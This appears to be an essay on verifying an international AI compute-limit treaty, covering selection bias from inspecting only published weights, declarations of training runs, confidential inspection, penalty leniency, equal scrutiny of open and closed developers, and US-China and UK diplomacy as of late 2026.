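Suppose developers carry out 50 large training runs in a year, and ten of those runs break the agreement. The developers publish 20 of the lawful models and none of the illegal ones. Investigators who examine every published model with a perfect method will still miss all ten violations. If inspectors instead picked 20 of the 50 runs at random, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.3%.

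Examining only published models creates a selection problem. Violators decide which models investigators see, so a clean record among published models is weak evidence about unpublished ones. Better forensic methods can make the record more misleading, because violators that might once have risked publishing will keep their models private. START I avoided this problem by covering every missile flight test, so neither side could choose which tests the other learned about.

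If published weights are checked, violators still have to give up the gains from release. That might be enough to keep a start-up like Moonshot within the rules, since it depends on those gains, but it would not discourage a secret military program that never intended to publish a model.

Selection bias can also make open developers look worse than they are. If all the proven violations come from published weights, treaty partners may conclude that open developers break the rules more often, when their violations are just easier to prove because anyone can examine their models. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so that mistake could easily become a diplomatic dispute.

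### How better checks shrink the problem

In the example, developers kept 30 models private, and ten of those were illegal. Suppose inspectors start checking data centers and catch some share of the illegal runs. Suppose an investigator would also have a separate 50% chance of detecting a violation from published weights. The table shows what happens as the checks improve.

| Illegal runs caught by data center checks | Illegal runs among the private models not caught | Added detection risk from publishing an illegal model |
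|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 30 (33%) | 50 points |
| 50% | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 points |
| 90% | 1 of 21 (5%) | 5 points |

With good checks, withholding hides little, and treaty partners have much less reason to suspect a lawful developer that keeps its weights private.

Five points might be low enough for a company to publish anyway, but a state has more at stake. The state in the earlier example would gain $1 billion from release and lose $100 billion if caught. Publishing an illegal model would make sense only if the other checks would catch the breach at least 98% of the time. At that level, the breach would cost $98 billion on average, so the state would be foolish to break the agreement. Good checks would therefore work mainly by preventing violations, and lawful models would be safe to publish.

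They would be safe only if investigators rarely accused the innocent. A 1% chance of a false finding would cost the same state $1 billion on average, enough to cancel its gain from release. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be far off, so a state with a lawful model near the ceiling could reasonably keep it private unless it could prove its innocence another way.

### Rules that could protect openness

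Requiring developers to declare every large training run, whether or not they plan to publish the model, would help provide that proof. If an outsider's estimate was too high, inspectors could check it against the declared run and its records. The requirement would also make publishing an illegal model riskier, because a model that matched no declaration would be evidence of a breach.

Declaring training runs requires paperwork, and leaked declarations could reveal a developer's plans to competitors. The best objection is that violators won't declare their runs, so the requirement accomplishes little without chip tracking.

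An agreement could also backfire for a Chinese company with restricted chips. An honest declaration might lead to American penalties over how the company got the chips, even if its training run was well within the treaty's limits. The company would then have a reason to hide the run and withhold the model. The United States could promise not to use treaty declarations in export-control cases, but it would give up valuable evidence, and Congress might see the promise as an amnesty for smuggling.

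**Inspecting unreleased models in confidence.** Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test a private model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would see the test result but not the weights, and could confirm that these were the weights the developer had trained or deployed. In principle, they could look for a hardware fingerprint this way. Closed models would then face some of the same scrutiny as open ones, so a developer would gain less by withholding the weights.

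The main drawback is the security risk. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government, and a leak could give a rival the developer's most valuable asset. Baker and colleagues add that careless verification could slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls it.

A harder objection is that the developer could show inspectors a compliant model and hide an illegal one. To rule this out, inspectors would have to match every large block of chip time to a model, so confidential inspection depends on compute accounting. Confidential inspection might also slightly reduce open-weight release, because a company that can prove its compliance in private has one less reason to publish its weights.

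Governments could reduce the penalty for a breach they discover from weights that the developer published. The rule-breaking developer described earlier would gain $300 million from release and lose $2 billion if caught, and it has a 60% chance of being caught if it publishes. If it withholds the weights, the chance falls to 10%, which costs it $200 million on average.

| Reduction in the penalty | Average result if it publishes | Better choice |
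|---|---|---|
| None | −$900 million | Withhold |
| 50% | −$300 million | Withhold |
| 60% | −$180 million | Publish |
| 90% | +$180 million | Publish |

The developer switches to publishing once the reduction passes about 58%. Authorities then discover the breach 60% of the time instead of 10%, and the public gets an open model, but breaking the rule also becomes cheaper. With a 60% reduction, the violator is only $20 million better off than if it had hidden the model. Above 75%, the gain from release exceeds the expected penalty, which other developers would surely notice.

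The best objection to leniency is the risk of rewarding violators, because governments don't know companies' gains or chances of detection well enough to aim for such a narrow range. They could limit the damage by offering the reduction only once, or only to developers that report their own breach before publishing. Leniency would be even less effective under a treaty, because a promise of lighter penalties can't restore rivals' trust.

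Inspectors could choose which developers to check by how much compute they control, whether or not they publish weights. Two companies with 10,000 chips each would then face the same visits and penalties, so publishing weights would no longer attract extra official attention. China might also insist on a rule like this before signing.

Inspecting closed models under an international agreement would be expensive. Anyone can download an open model, but inspectors need permission, staff and secure equipment to check a closed one. American companies that have kept their models private would face much of the intrusion.

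The best objection is that equal scrutiny is impossible, because a treaty can't stop outsiders from examining published weights. Governments could still agree that a public forensic finding justifies an inspection but not an automatic penalty, and apply the same standard of proof to developers of open and closed models. Stricter safety tests for open models would be compatible with these rules, since the tests concern what a model can do and not how the developer trained it.

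Negotiators who wanted to protect open release would do best to start with declarations and equal scrutiny, which help lawful developers without making violations more attractive. Confidential inspection could eventually help more, but the technology isn't ready. Leniency seems the weakest of the four options.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*,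 2026).

The preparatory talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dialogue therefore seems unlikely to resolve the dispute over those controls, where hardware fingerprints matter most.

The next round of U.S.-China AI talks was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Pre-release checks could one day include inspecting private weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects much more modest steps at first, such as limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow even those.

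Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a compute limit or inspections.

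Britain has a broader plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
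- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors

The third comes closest to the inspections that Baker, Scher and their colleagues have in mind. Burnham's office doesn't mention weights or a compute limit, but the details are still to come. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

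The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could take a while, because the plan needs support from both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. Any independent checks in the Compact may have to be voluntary at first, because Trump opposes strong regulation. A developer with an illegal or embarrassing model could then decline the checks or offer the experts a different model.
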